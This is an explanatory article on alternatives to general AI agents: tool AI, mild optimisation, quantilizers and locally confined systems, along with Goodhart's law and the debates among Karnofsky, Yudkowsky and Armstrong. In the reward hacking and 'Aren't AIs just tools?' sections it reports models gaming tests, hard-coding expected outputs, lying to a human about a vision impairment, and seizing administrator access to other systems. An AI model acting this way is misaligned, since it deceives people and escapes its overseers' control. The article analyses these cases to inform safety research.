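# Tool AI, Limited Optimisation and Locally Confined AI as Alternatives to General AI Agents

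## Three ways to limit an AI system

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions over many steps to reach a goal, with little human involvement. A general AI agent can do this for most kinds of cognitive work, whereas a self-driving car does it only for driving. Instead of general agents, some researchers, companies and campaigners would rather build systems that search less hard for the best result, that advise people but leave them to act, or that work only within a narrow setting.

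These proposals now compete with general agents that are already on the market. As of late 2026, companies sell agents that write, test and run software with few human decisions. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) cites a survey in which 99% of 1,000 developers of business AI were exploring or building agents.

### Agents, tools and proxies

A parcel company that wants to deliver across a country, on time and cheaply, has to place depots, buy vans, hire drivers and plan routes. A tool AI would compute a plan, report it and stop, leaving a manager to decide what to do with it. An agent would itself lease the depots, sign the contracts and reroute the vans when a road closes. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) draws the same distinction between a financial adviser that can only recommend trades and one that executes them. A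 system that only makes predictions, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is also a tool. Chai and Railton note that people do not usually count such systems as agents.

Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without human decisions along the way, and generality is the breadth of tasks it can do. Anthony Aguirre, whose plan for legal limits has its own section, adds intelligence as a third dimension. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy and generality. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, gets 3 for autonomy and 1 for generality. ChatGPT-3.5 gets 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality, and a Waymo self-driving taxi gets 4 and 2. The most autonomous of these systems is not the most general, so a designer can limit one property while increasing the other.

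Optimisation means searching among possible actions for those that score highest on some measure. The parcel company cannot write down everything it means by good service, so it has to pick a number, such as the share of parcels logged as delivered on time, minus costs. The system receives this number as a proxy, an imperfect substitute for what people want. Engineers call the number a reward when they use it to train a system.

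### Goodhart's law

The worry about general agents has two steps, and the first concerns proxies. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," is too strong, and the mathematics shows where it fails.

Suppose the company scores thousands of plans and picks from the top. Each score is the plan's real quality plus an error. If the errors are modest and random, the winning plan ranks first partly by luck, and its real quality will be lower than its score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) models each gain in score as split between quality and error in proportion to their variances. If quality has three times the variance of the error, each extra point of score brings three quarters of a point of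 real quality. Quality still rises with the score, so searching harder does no harm.

Harm requires what *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls extremal Goodhart, in which a hard enough search leaves the range of ordinary plans where score and quality went together. For a delivery firm, the ordinary plans that score well are those with punctual vans. A plan far outside that range, in which drivers log every parcel as delivered while it is still at the depot gate, scores almost perfectly but delivers nothing.

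*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) derives conditions for both outcomes. In the case it calls benign, quality and error both follow bell curves, and quality varies more. Expected quality then keeps increasing as the cutoff rises, even though the correlation between score and quality among the top plans falls to zero. In the other case, errors are occasionally enormous and those errors tend to come with poor quality, much as in the depot-gate plan. Expected quality then falls towards zero as the cutoff rises; in one setting of the model, doubling the cutoff reduces it to a quarter. How badly a proxy fails therefore depends on how extreme its errors can get and how those errors relate to quality. The paper notes that outside a model, nobody can observe the true goal or the error directly.

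In experiments on language models, optimising against a proxy for human judgement has sometimes stopped improving results and sometimes made them worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set the pattern for these experiments. It used a fixed "gold" model in place of human judgement and trained a proxy model on the gold model's verdicts. As optimisation against the proxy continued, the gold model's score first rose and then fell. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested how far more data delays the problem, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons between pairs of answers. The attainable gain grew roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K measures how far optimisation has moved the system from its starting behaviour. Raising K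 beyond about log M adds risk and no gain. Collecting more comparisons also helps little, since the formula, taken at face value, implies that going from 300,000 to 600,000 raises the attainable gain by less than 3%.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a clearer case, from training a model for legal reasoning. The proxy reward, which favoured surface features such as citations and legal vocabulary, rose from −0.5 to +1.7 over about 15,000 scored answers, while the true reward stayed near zero.

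Reward hacking usually means scoring well on the reward in a way the designers did not want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that some researchers reserve the term for cases where the true result gets worse. That definition would exclude the legal model, whose true reward stayed flat. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts with the old example of a simulated boat that circled to collect bonuses and never finished its race. Recent examples are more elaborate. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking tests attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to get the answers. They had earlier gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's internal systems. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol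 than by any other public model it had run on the same test software.

Rogero finds that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways, but studies disagree about whether they do it more often. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found in one analysis of hacking tests that every model tried to cheat some of the time, with no clear relation to capability.

The argument that this ends in catastrophe is so far theoretical. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a version of it for an agent that pursues a fixed proxy scored only on outcomes. Its example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. If the agent does nothing, the grid runs as before. If it acts at random, it causes minor disruptions at worst, since even getting a change accepted takes competence. Disaster becomes likely only when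 the agent is good enough to find the highest-scoring outcome, because specifying a safe score would take more information than designers could practically supply. Capping the agent's capability at the right level avoids disaster and still yields something valuable.

The argument depends largely on the assumption that nearly all possible outcomes are far worse than the present state of things, so that a powerful search with the wrong target almost always leads to a terrible outcome. A reader who doubts this, or who expects people to correct the proxy along the way, can accept the proof without being alarmed by it.

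### Instrumental goals

The other step concerns instrumental goals, which are things worth having for almost any final goal, such as resources or continued operation. The parcel agent would do better on nearly any target with more vans, cash and computing power, and it would deliver nothing once someone switched it off. Nobody has to program in a tendency to pursue such goals. Steve Omohundro made the general argument from economic first principles in 2008. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) summarises it as the claim that any efficient goal-directed system would tend to improve its own efficiency, protect its goal from change, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

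Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the argument conflates three claims: that power would help with most goals, that agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third. Thorstad writes that money would help with many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank, because he cares about other things too. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic, but he proves that an agent's options often cannot be ranked by power without some knowledge of its final goals, so the thesis predicts less than it seems to. It predicts more for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

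Thorstad also expects language models to understand their instructions too well to take them to monstrous extremes. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and its answer was no. That answer is weak evidence of how a model would act. In a 2025 METR test that Rogero reproduces, a model hacked its task in 80% of runs, and adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%. The OpenAI incident looks like a small instance of Thorstad's middle claim, since control over other systems was apparently a means to a test score, but it does not support his last claim.

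### What each limit restricts

One kind of limit restricts how hard the system searches. Mild optimisation means searching for a good result while deliberately stopping short of the highest score. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives the example of a system that paints one car pink and then stops, without pursuing tiny gains in its car-painting score. The parcel company's version would settle for a plan like one a competent human planner might draw up, and would never reach the depot-gate trick. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues for such a limit on general-purpose AI in particular. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives a safe stopping point for a designer who knows how far the proxy can diverge from the true reward, but stopping there can forgo real improvement that further search would have found.

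Another kind restricts what the system does with its answer, so that it advises and people act. A planner that only prints plans does not lease depots or gather vans itself. But its proxy may be just as bad. Rogero cites a model that took no actions but learned to spot pneumonia on X-rays partly by recognising which hospital had taken the scan, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Advice also affects the world through the people who follow it. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale of impact, a system with comprehensive influence exercised only through human intermediaries gets a 4 out of 5, the same as the Waymo taxi. And the limit may be easy to remove, because it often lies in the scaffold, the ordinary software around a model that calls it repeatedly and connects it to other programs. If the company gives the planner access to its bank account and contracts system, the same model will be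 running an agent.

The third way is to confine the system to a local context, a setting bounded in time, space or subject, beyond which it neither acts nor has anything to gain. Both conditions are necessary. Suppose the company's agent can command only the vans in one city, but its reward is national profit over ten years. It could then increase its reward by exploiting any gap in its confinement. Myopia, the property of being trained or built to count only near-term reward, removes the incentive to pursue later gains. For example, an agent that counts only today's deliveries gains nothing from a depot that opens next spring.

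A system can have any of these limits without the others, as some variants of the delivery system show.

| Delivery system | Search | Role | Reach and stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that runs the whole company for maximum score | Hard | Acts | National, no end date |
| Planner that prints the best of a billion depot layouts | Hard | Advises | National, twenty years |
| Agent that carries out ordinary, good-enough plans | Mild | Acts | National, no end date |
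| Robot that packs one van as tightly as possible | Hard | Acts | One van, one hour |
| App that suggests a decent route to a driver | Mild | Advises | One van, one day |

The packing robot's job is harmless if the robot is weak, but a very capable robot may put great effort into even a small job. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* illustrates this with the enchanted broomstick from Disney's "sorcerer's apprentice", which has to fill a cauldron. The broomstick scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by one o'clock, and 0 otherwise. The job has a place, a deadline and a maximum score, but the broomstick can never be quite certain that the cauldron is full, since its cameras might be faulty. Another bucket raises the probability from 0.999 to 0.9999, so a broomstick that maximises its expected score keeps pouring until the workshop floods. Telling it to accept any plan with at least a 95% chance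 of success removes the reason for endless effort, but still permits the flood, because flooding the room also fills the cauldron. The entry on mild optimisation therefore treats mild search, low side effects and small tasks as complements.

Every proposal raises the questions of whether the limit does what its designers claim, in proof, in experiment or in use, and whether anyone would keep it if rivals did not. Competitive pressure is the gain a firm or state gets, or the loss it avoids, by dropping a limit that its rivals may drop. For example, if a road closes at three in the morning, a company whose planner has to wait for a manager's approval loses hours to one whose agent reroutes the vans immediately.

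## Holden Karnofsky's proposal to build tools instead of agents

The name "tool AI" comes from a charity review. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and people kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute wanted to work out how to give a machine far more intelligent than people goals compatible with human ones, before anyone built such a machine. Karnofsky declined to recommend it. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, even if a hundred leading experts had checked a theory of how to do this, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. He admitted he had no tight argument for the figure. He proposed instead to build a machine that works out what to do but leaves people to do it,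 which would allow testing.

### Calculate, then display

Karnofsky describes tools and agents as two-step programs that share the first step. The program uses data D to calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P. An agent then executes A, while a tool summarises the calculation for a person, explaining what A is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions would also score well on P. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can make the program either a tool or an agent.

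Karnofsky's example is Google Maps, which scores several routes on distance and likely traffic and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. The route calculation looks for a high score, but the software as a whole does not maximise anything. No part of it searches for the wording or map colours most likely to make the driver obey, so Karnofsky sees no reason to expect it to trick the driver. For him, this also separates a tool from the "oracle" of earlier debates, an AI with its own goals that people confine and put questions to.

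Karnofsky claims that tools are safer, since people could inspect the machine's reasoning without fear of deliberate deception. They could also test a proposed goal by reading the plans it leads to before giving that goal to any agent. And he claims that tools are the natural way to build software. IBM's Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have displayed its candidate answers with a score for each. He suspects, without much confidence, that intelligence itself consists of considering actions and scoring them before carrying any out. If so, a programmer could always have the program stop after scoring.

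Karnofsky answered some objections. A tool that needs more data can report what it needs and why, and people can automate that step once it has gone well many times. A tool that improves its own software can run for a set number of rounds and end as a better tool. Another objection was that someone would build an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals. He replied that a person so reckless would also ignore the institute's safety theory, and that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is a fair point against the institute, but in making it he also concedes that building tools does not by itself keep people from building agents.

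### Yudkowsky's reply

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012), the institute's best-known researcher, argues that the display step is much harder than it sounds. He works from a sketch of a program that Karnofsky had written during a discussion with the investor Jaan Tallinn. The program turns a user's request into a scoring function, predicts the outcome of every possible action, and reports the action that scores highest. Yudkowsky lists four parts that nobody had explained: how the program determines what the user wants, how it predicts outcomes, how it searches without trying every action, and how it explains the result.

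The first of these is the proxy problem again, which affects planners as much as agents. The search adds another difficulty. A computer can count the moves in any proposed solution to a Rubik's Cube exactly, yet mathematicians and programmers took some thirty years to show that 20 moves are always enough and sometimes necessary. In a problem as open as "figure out how to do X", no program will find the true optimum, only whatever good answer its method happens to reach. Even a user who has specified the score perfectly therefore does not know what kind of plan to expect.

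Someone then has to check the plan. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full explanation is a tree of billions of positions. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence for a cancer-curing protein, people may be unable to confirm even that the protein folds as the planner predicts. Whoever carries out such a plan adds no judgement of their own. *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a later discussion of the same problem, argues that the danger lies in the search for powerful plans, which is equally hard to make safe whether an agent or an oracle runs it.

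This objection is weak for plans that are easy to check, even if they were hard to find. Anyone can test a 20-move solution by turning the cube, and a laboratory can make the protein and see what it does. The objection is strong for plans that can be fully tested only by carrying them out. A twenty-year depot network is closer to this kind, although the company could still try it in one region first.

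### When the answer changes the outcome

A natural remedy is to require that the plan be understandable, and to score the program on how well its user understands it. Yudkowsky objects that the program is then choosing words for their effect on a reader. In an example he borrows from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program answers that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost and makes the forecast accurate. If designers ignore accuracy and score only the outcome, the program may instead print a falsehood that leads the reader to do what scores well.

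In a milder hypothetical case, a planner forecasts that a depot will fail, the manager stops investing in it, and it fails. A commenter under *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of this part of the review, traced the difficulty to an ambiguity in the word "predict". The program might predict what follows if people carry out action A, or what follows if the program prints A. Under the second reading, the score for A includes readers' reactions to the output, so the program searches over those reactions too.

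Karnofsky's answer was that the program's search should not consider people's reactions to its output. In the comments under *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, he applied the idea to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical specification of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. The program would compute AIXI's best policy and print it with a fixed routine that maximises nothing. A second fixed routine would answer questions about the policy's effects, and the program would contain no code for carrying out the policy. People would adjust the goal until the printed policy looked safe, then implement it by other means. They would automate more of the process only after many good results.

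Yudkowsky replied that AIXI cannot do this. Its equation scores only the machine's own sensory input, so nobody can use it to state a goal about the outside world. AIXI might also represent that world internally in any form, so a fixed routine could not reliably translate its representations. His broader point was that an explanation has to select which effects to report. For example, a plan to free up computer storage might work by overwriting everyone's music collection. A routine with no information that people value music may not list the loss among the effects, and one that lists every changed file will never finish. He accepted that someone might build a superhuman planner whose thoughts people could read, but expected it to be hard.

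Karnofsky and Yudkowsky never agreed on how hard it would be to make a tool's output understandable. Karnofsky pointed out that Google Maps does not think as he does either, yet its display is perfectly clear. Yudkowsky answered with the program that won the million-dollar Netflix Prize for predicting film ratings, a blend of 107 algorithms whose recommendations were much harder to explain. Karnofsky guessed that its builders had good ways to see why it made its recommendations. He was right that a fixed display removes the incentive to manipulate. But such a display may also omit the fact that would have made the reader refuse, and Yudkowsky's music example does not depend on manipulation.

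Yudkowsky had the stronger argument on whether tools are the natural form of software. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without a person's approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the software that consults them, but it is a small part of all software. Commenters on the *Singularity Institute Objection 2* repost added autopilots and guided missiles as examples, and predicted that speed would turn other tools into agents. The writer Gwern Branwen later expanded that idea into a full economic argument.

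Yudkowsky wrote that he had tried to state precisely the benefit of having a person approve a machine's suggestion, but had made little progress. He did not claim that human approval is worthless.

### Armstrong's argument that the best plan is an agent

Two years later, in *Tools want to become agents*, the AI risk researcher Stuart Armstrong (2014) argued that a tool could undo its own limit by doing its job well. He supposes that someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve some goal, using only the resources its controller has. The most useful of those resources is the AI itself, so for almost any goal, one of the best plans is to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. This plan gets better as the AI becomes more capable. The parcel planner, comparing ways to handle closed roads, would rank letting its own software redirect the vans above waking a manager.

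Several commenters thought this was circular. One wrote that a system able to plan its own conversion into an agent is already an agent by definition. Armstrong answered that the system need only rank plans by quality, and the top plan happens to be "use this software as an agent". His answer holds up, since a travel planner that compares driving, taking the train and riding in a self-driving car may rank the self-driving car first without gaining anything from the choice. But it also weakens the title's claim, because the tool does not want anything. It recommends a plan, and a manager who recognises what the plan involves can reject it.

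Armstrong anticipates ways a planning tool could end up acting as an agent even if it is told to leave itself out of the available resources. A complicated plan might turn the tool into an agent as a side effect, or copy its software into one. People might also come to consult the tool so often, and follow its advice so faithfully, that it would be acting through them.

A tool's conversion into an agent is a real danger only if it is hidden, and another commenter saw no reason why a single-minded planner would hide anything. Armstrong replied with an example of two plans that would both give the AI resources and make it an agent. One is described honestly, while the other's description promises everyone a hug and a pony. If the program ranks plans by their chance of success once people start on them, the honest plan scores lower because somebody will read it and object. The program then proposes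 the dishonest one without any intention to deceive. This stronger half of Armstrong's argument, like Yudkowsky's example of the patient, works only if the program's search includes the descriptions. Karnofsky's fixed display routine would give both plans the same description.

One commenter suggested that the user could limit the request by telling the tool to do a finite thing and stop. Armstrong replied that a program can stop after printing a plan whose effects continue indefinitely. When the commenter said he did this every time he asked Google Maps for directions, someone else pointed out that Google's engineers had narrowed the search for him to roads and ordinary cars. That explains why Google Maps is safe, and it is a reason to doubt how much the example tells us about a general planner.

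Tools may be most likely to become agents through users' growing trust, without the tools' plans playing any part. A commenter on *Tools want to become agents* observed that in ordinary office automation, a program first answers questions, then becomes a trusted tool, and finally runs unattended in the background.

### Karnofsky's change of mind, and Yudkowsky's limited tasks

By 2016 Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and had come to regard AI risk as an outstanding cause to fund. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* gives his reasons, including a change in his view of experts. He had assumed that computer scientists ignored the institute because they had a good counterargument, probably the difference between tools and agents. But after Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to their attention in 2014,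 he saw no AI researcher make that argument.

The other part was that he had learned more about deep learning, which trains large networks on data, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of its actions. Reinforcement learning seemed to make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool, and both methods made it extremely hard to see how a system reached its answers. His 2012 argument applied wherever programmers could separate the calculation from the action, but a trained network may go straight from a situation to an action without producing a readable list of scored options to print. Karnofsky still thought the tool approach had some potential, but saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

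Yudkowsky came to favour a different kind of limit. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes his idea of a general AI that carries out a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with a bounded amount of effort. A "Sovereign", by contrast, pursues long-term goals in the world on its own. A task-limited system can ask its users about doubtful points as it works, and needs only as much power as the task requires. Its designers have to explain one task to it safely, which may be easier than explaining everything people value. Oracles that only answer questions are one type of task-limited system. The expected gain is modest, from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult", and a drawback is that the people who give the orders hold great power for as long as the system runs.

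A limited AGI is still an agent. Yudkowsky's *Limited AGI* describes the principle as avoiding a dangerous search altogether, rather than trying to ensure that it returns the right answer. But resources and ability are instrumental goals, so designers would have to stop the system from seeking them at every step. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* uses an order to paint all the world's cars pink to illustrate what else a safe system needs. The system must not paint everything else in case some of it is a car, or use white paint under pink light because white is cheaper. If it builds tiny machines to do the painting, the stop button has to stop them too.

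A system with a small task can still optimise a bad proxy. A commenter there relays an example from the roboticist Chelsea Finn, whose team had trained a robot to recognise when a block was in a slot and then to put it there. The robot instead held the block far from the slot, in a position that looked correct to its cameras. Giving the robot information about the position of its joints apparently fixed the problem.

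Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted that the trade-off was worthwhile. In the discussion under *Task-directed AGI*, he argued that a system that needs a person for every medium- or long-term decision would be at an enormous disadvantage, especially once people needed AI help to make those decisions. He preferred a system that predicts what instructions its users would give and consults them only occasionally. Yudkowsky thought it would be much easier to build a system that makes a burrito with few side effects than one that correctly predicts what people would want in general.

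### Whether effectiveness makes a tool into an agent

The dispute has since moved from how programmers write software to what training produces. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, and they answer the tool proposal in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the book's website. They argue that engineers grow AI systems through training and cannot make them docile tools just by wishing. They say the systems "tend to get more driven" and behave more like agents as training makes them more effective.

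Yudkowsky and Soares cite several incidents as evidence. OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. When GPT-4 needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out programs, it told the worker that it had a vision impairment. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values without solving the problem, and users reported that it hid such shortcuts in other files. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete has grown exponentially, and they argue that longer tasks take more initiative.

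The incidents show that trained systems do things nobody asked for, but they are weaker evidence about why. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that companies are trying to build agents because customers and investors want them. A company that trains a model to act and gives it the means to act will get an agent, whether or not training it only to be effective would have produced one. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to train a system just as hard to give advice and never to act.

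Soares (2023) gives the theoretical argument in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. He uses "wanting" only for outward behaviour, so a system wants an outcome if it keeps steering towards it despite obstacles. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, unless it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Long projects in an unpredictable world constantly run into obstacles, so a system that completes them must be good at returning to its target. Being able to complete long tasks is therefore nearly the same as wanting in this sense. He adds that the target need not be the one used in training, just as evolution selected people for having descendants and people still invented birth control. A system that is good at removing obstacles would treat a person trying to switch it off as another obstacle.

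Soares makes a similar argument about tools. A chess program can't print all its moves before the game, because the opponent's possible replies multiply too fast, so someone has to run it again at every turn. A plan for a large scientific project couldn't be fully written out in advance either. Either the plan is to run a particular AI and do what it decides, in which case that AI is the thing to worry about, or a person feeds in each new observation and carries out one move after another without understanding them.

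The best reply to Soares, which commenters made, is that he uses "want" in two senses. A language model asked how to reach a goal will suggest ways around obstacles, and in his sense it wants the goal, but its goal changes with the request. The arguments for catastrophe require a goal that persists when the request changes and that people can neither see nor test for. A system that gives a good next step each time someone asks may complete a six-month project without having any such goal, particularly if people train it by judging whether each hour's work looks sensible. A later review under Soares's post adds that a system might want both to finish a project and to act with integrity, with integrity taking priority when the two conflict, as happens in people. It also lists the option of not building systems that pursue long projects on their own, despite the economic pressure to build them.

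Evidence so far does not fully support either side. In the METR test that Rogero reproduces, asking a model not to cheat made no difference, so the request did not fully control the goal. But the cheating was aimed at the score on the task at hand, and it is not evidence that the model carries an aim from one task to the next. Changing Karnofsky's second step from "execute" to "display" would not remove such a habit. A model that had learned to exploit scores could still recommend the depot-gate trick, though a manager could read the plan before any driver followed it.

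## Quantilizers, which limit how hard a system optimises

A parcel company could also avoid the depot-gate trick by ending the search before the system finds it, so that a manager wouldn't have to spot what is wrong with the plan. The simplest way to do this would be to tell the system to accept any plan that is good enough.

### Why "good enough" is not a safe instruction

Decision theorists call a system that accepts any option above a threshold a satisficer. The enchanted broomstick is one if it is told to accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong discussed another, which makes paperclips and needs an expected total of nine. It can stop once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, and it has no reason to make more or to keep recounting them.

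Armstrong's objection is that a satisficer that can rewrite its own software has an easy way to pass its threshold: turning itself into a maximiser. A maximiser always takes the option with the highest expected score, while a satisficer sometimes takes a lower one, so the expected score is at least as high with a maximiser in charge. Becoming a maximiser may be simpler for the satisficer than carrying out a complicated plan of its own.

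A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its target only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. The satisficer, whose target is nine paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If it loses the toss, it gets eight paperclips. If it wins, the host offers it nine, and it gets ten if it declines. The satisficer knows it would accept the nine, so its expected total is only 8.5. As a maximiser it would decline and get ten, which raises the expected total to nine, so it rewrites itself before the toss. A satisficer that chose its whole strategy in advance would not need the rewrite, but it would play the same way as the maximiser.

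Other commenters pointed out that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change. Armstrong replied that it has no reason not to change either, since becoming a maximiser also meets the target. His title is too strong, because the threshold only permits the change, except in cases like the game show. That is still a problem, because the rule does not determine which acceptable option the system will take, and some are terrible. The paperclip satisficer would accept one chance in 10<sup>100</sup> of making 10<sup>101</sup> paperclips, because the expected total is ten.

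Designers could rule out that gamble by capping the score, so that paperclips beyond the ninth add nothing to it. But the system would still maximise the capped score, as the broomstick does when it pours until the workshop floods.

### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer as a way to choose among the good options. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the method. It uses a score and a base distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible action, such as how likely a person would be to take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks from that fraction at random, in proportion to the base probabilities. With q at 100%, it imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser, though only over actions that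 the base distribution contains.

Taylor's main theorem limits the harm this can do, even when nobody knows which actions are harmful. Write D(a) for the probability of action a under the base distribution, Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) for its cost, which is zero or more. The actions that survive the cutoff had a total probability of q, so the quantilizer has to scale them up by 1/q to make their probabilities add up to one. Everything else gets zero. So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action, and multiplying by c(a) and adding up gives

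Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

If a quantilizer picks from the top fraction q of actions in the base distribution, its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of imitation, which samples from the whole distribution. Picking from the top 10% therefore causes at most ten times as much expected harm as imitation, and picking from the top 1% at most a hundred times as much.

No other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score. A rule that gave some action more than D(a)/q probability would break the bound if the whole cost lay in that action. A quantilizer maximises expected score within this cap by giving the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the cap allows.

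Suppose the parcel company has 10,000 equally likely plans of the kind its planners might draw up. One of them, the depot-gate trick, has the highest score but would ruin the company.

| Setting | Plans it picks from | Chance of the trick in one use | Chance over 100 independent uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 100% (imitation) | 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% |
| q = 10% | 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| q = 1% | 100 | 1% | 63% |
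| q = 0.1% | 10 | 10% | over 99.9% |
| Maximiser | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The maximiser picks the trick every time, while the 1% quantilizer picks it one time in a hundred, the maximum the theorem allows. This is a great improvement if the company makes the decision once, but much less of one if it makes the decision every morning, because the chance of picking the trick at least once grows with each repetition.

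Taylor's *Another view of quantilizers* gives one way to think about choosing q. It treats the score as an estimate of what people want, one that is accurate on average over the base distribution but may be badly wrong about rare actions. If the score overstates the true value of ordinary actions by ε on average, the true value of the quantilizer's choice is on average at least its average score minus ε/q. Say the company's ordinary plans have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the score overstates their value by one point on average. Imitation then guarantees 50 − 1 = 49 points. Setting q to 10% guarantees 95 − 10 = 85, close to the best possible figure of about 86, at a q of 14%. Setting q to 1% guarantees only 99.5 − 100 = −0.5. Taylor's rule is to act only if the guaranteed value is above zero, so the company should not use the 1% quantilizer in this example.

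### Where the base distribution comes from

A quantilizer's safety comes entirely from its base distribution, which someone has to supply. Human behaviour is the usual suggestion, since people seldom flood workshops or seize computing power to deliver parcels. Taylor can also use it to answer Armstrong's point that building a maximiser is a good way to pass a threshold. Building one is a strange thing for a parcel planner to do, so the base distribution gives it a tiny probability, which the quantilizer can raise by a factor of at most 1/q. This answer is weaker now than it was in 2015, because a planner today may quite ordinarily hand the job to a commercial AI agent, and a base distribution drawn from current office work would include that as normal behaviour.

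MIRI also reports that quantilizers are weak where ordinary actions tend to turn out either very well or very badly. Great harms and great benefits may cancel out in the base distribution, and a quantilizer can multiply the harms without keeping the benefits. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) shows that quantilizing gives the best guarantee if the harms that the score leaves out may be of any size but the benefits it leaves out are limited. If those benefits may also be of any size, only imitation has a guarantee. If the omitted harms are limited but the omitted benefits are not, either imitation or plain maximising has the best guarantee. A designer therefore has to know something about the errors in the score before deciding to quantilize.

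Nobody can write down the probability of everything a careful planner might do, so in practice a model has to learn this distribution from examples, and it may give some probability to actions the planner would never take. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proposes a "pessimistic" imitator, which gives each action roughly the lowest probability that any plausible model of the planner would give it, and asks for help when the models disagree. Keeping a system close to this imitator limits it at least as tightly as keeping it close to the real planner would. The paper summarises this principle as "Don't do anything I might never do". However, plausible models may disagree about nearly everything, in which case the imitator could take almost no actions and would often have to ask its human supervisors for help.

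### Repeated use and lost performance

The 63% in the table assumes that each use is separately dangerous. The risk can be much higher when the harm comes from a combination of choices. Suppose one ordinary daily plan in ten skips van maintenance, and these plans score best because they save money. One missed service does no harm, but ten in a row wreck the fleet. Planners who skip maintenance at random one day in ten have a one in ten billion chance of skipping it ten days in a row. A quantilizer set to 10% and run afresh each morning skips it every day, so it is certain to wreck the fleet. Skipping is ten times as likely on each day, which is within the quantilizer's limit, but over ten days these factors multiply to ten billion.

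The factor of ten would hold for the total if harms added up from day to day, but the company can't be sure that they do. It could instead quantilize once over complete ten-day schedules, which restores the bound for the whole period. This gives up much of the benefit, because most schedules mix good and bad days. If daily scores are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 100, choosing from the top 10% each morning gives a daily average of 95, while choosing once from the top 10% of ten-day schedules gives about 66.

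A quantilizer is also poorly suited to tasks at which people almost never succeed. If one human attempt in a billion would produce a cure for some disease, q must be near one in a billion for the quantilizer to be likely to find it, and the guarantee then allows up to about a billion times the expected harm of an ordinary human attempt. The method suits tasks that people already do fairly well and want done somewhat better.

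Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a misleading score. A car had to climb out of a valley quickly but earned points for being far to the right. A hopping robot had to travel but earned points for leaning forward. In a pinball game, players could score many points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. He trained the quantilizers on recorded human play, ranging from 380 games of pinball to 3,835 attempts with the robot. He then compared them with ordinary imitation and with reinforcement learning on the misleading score.

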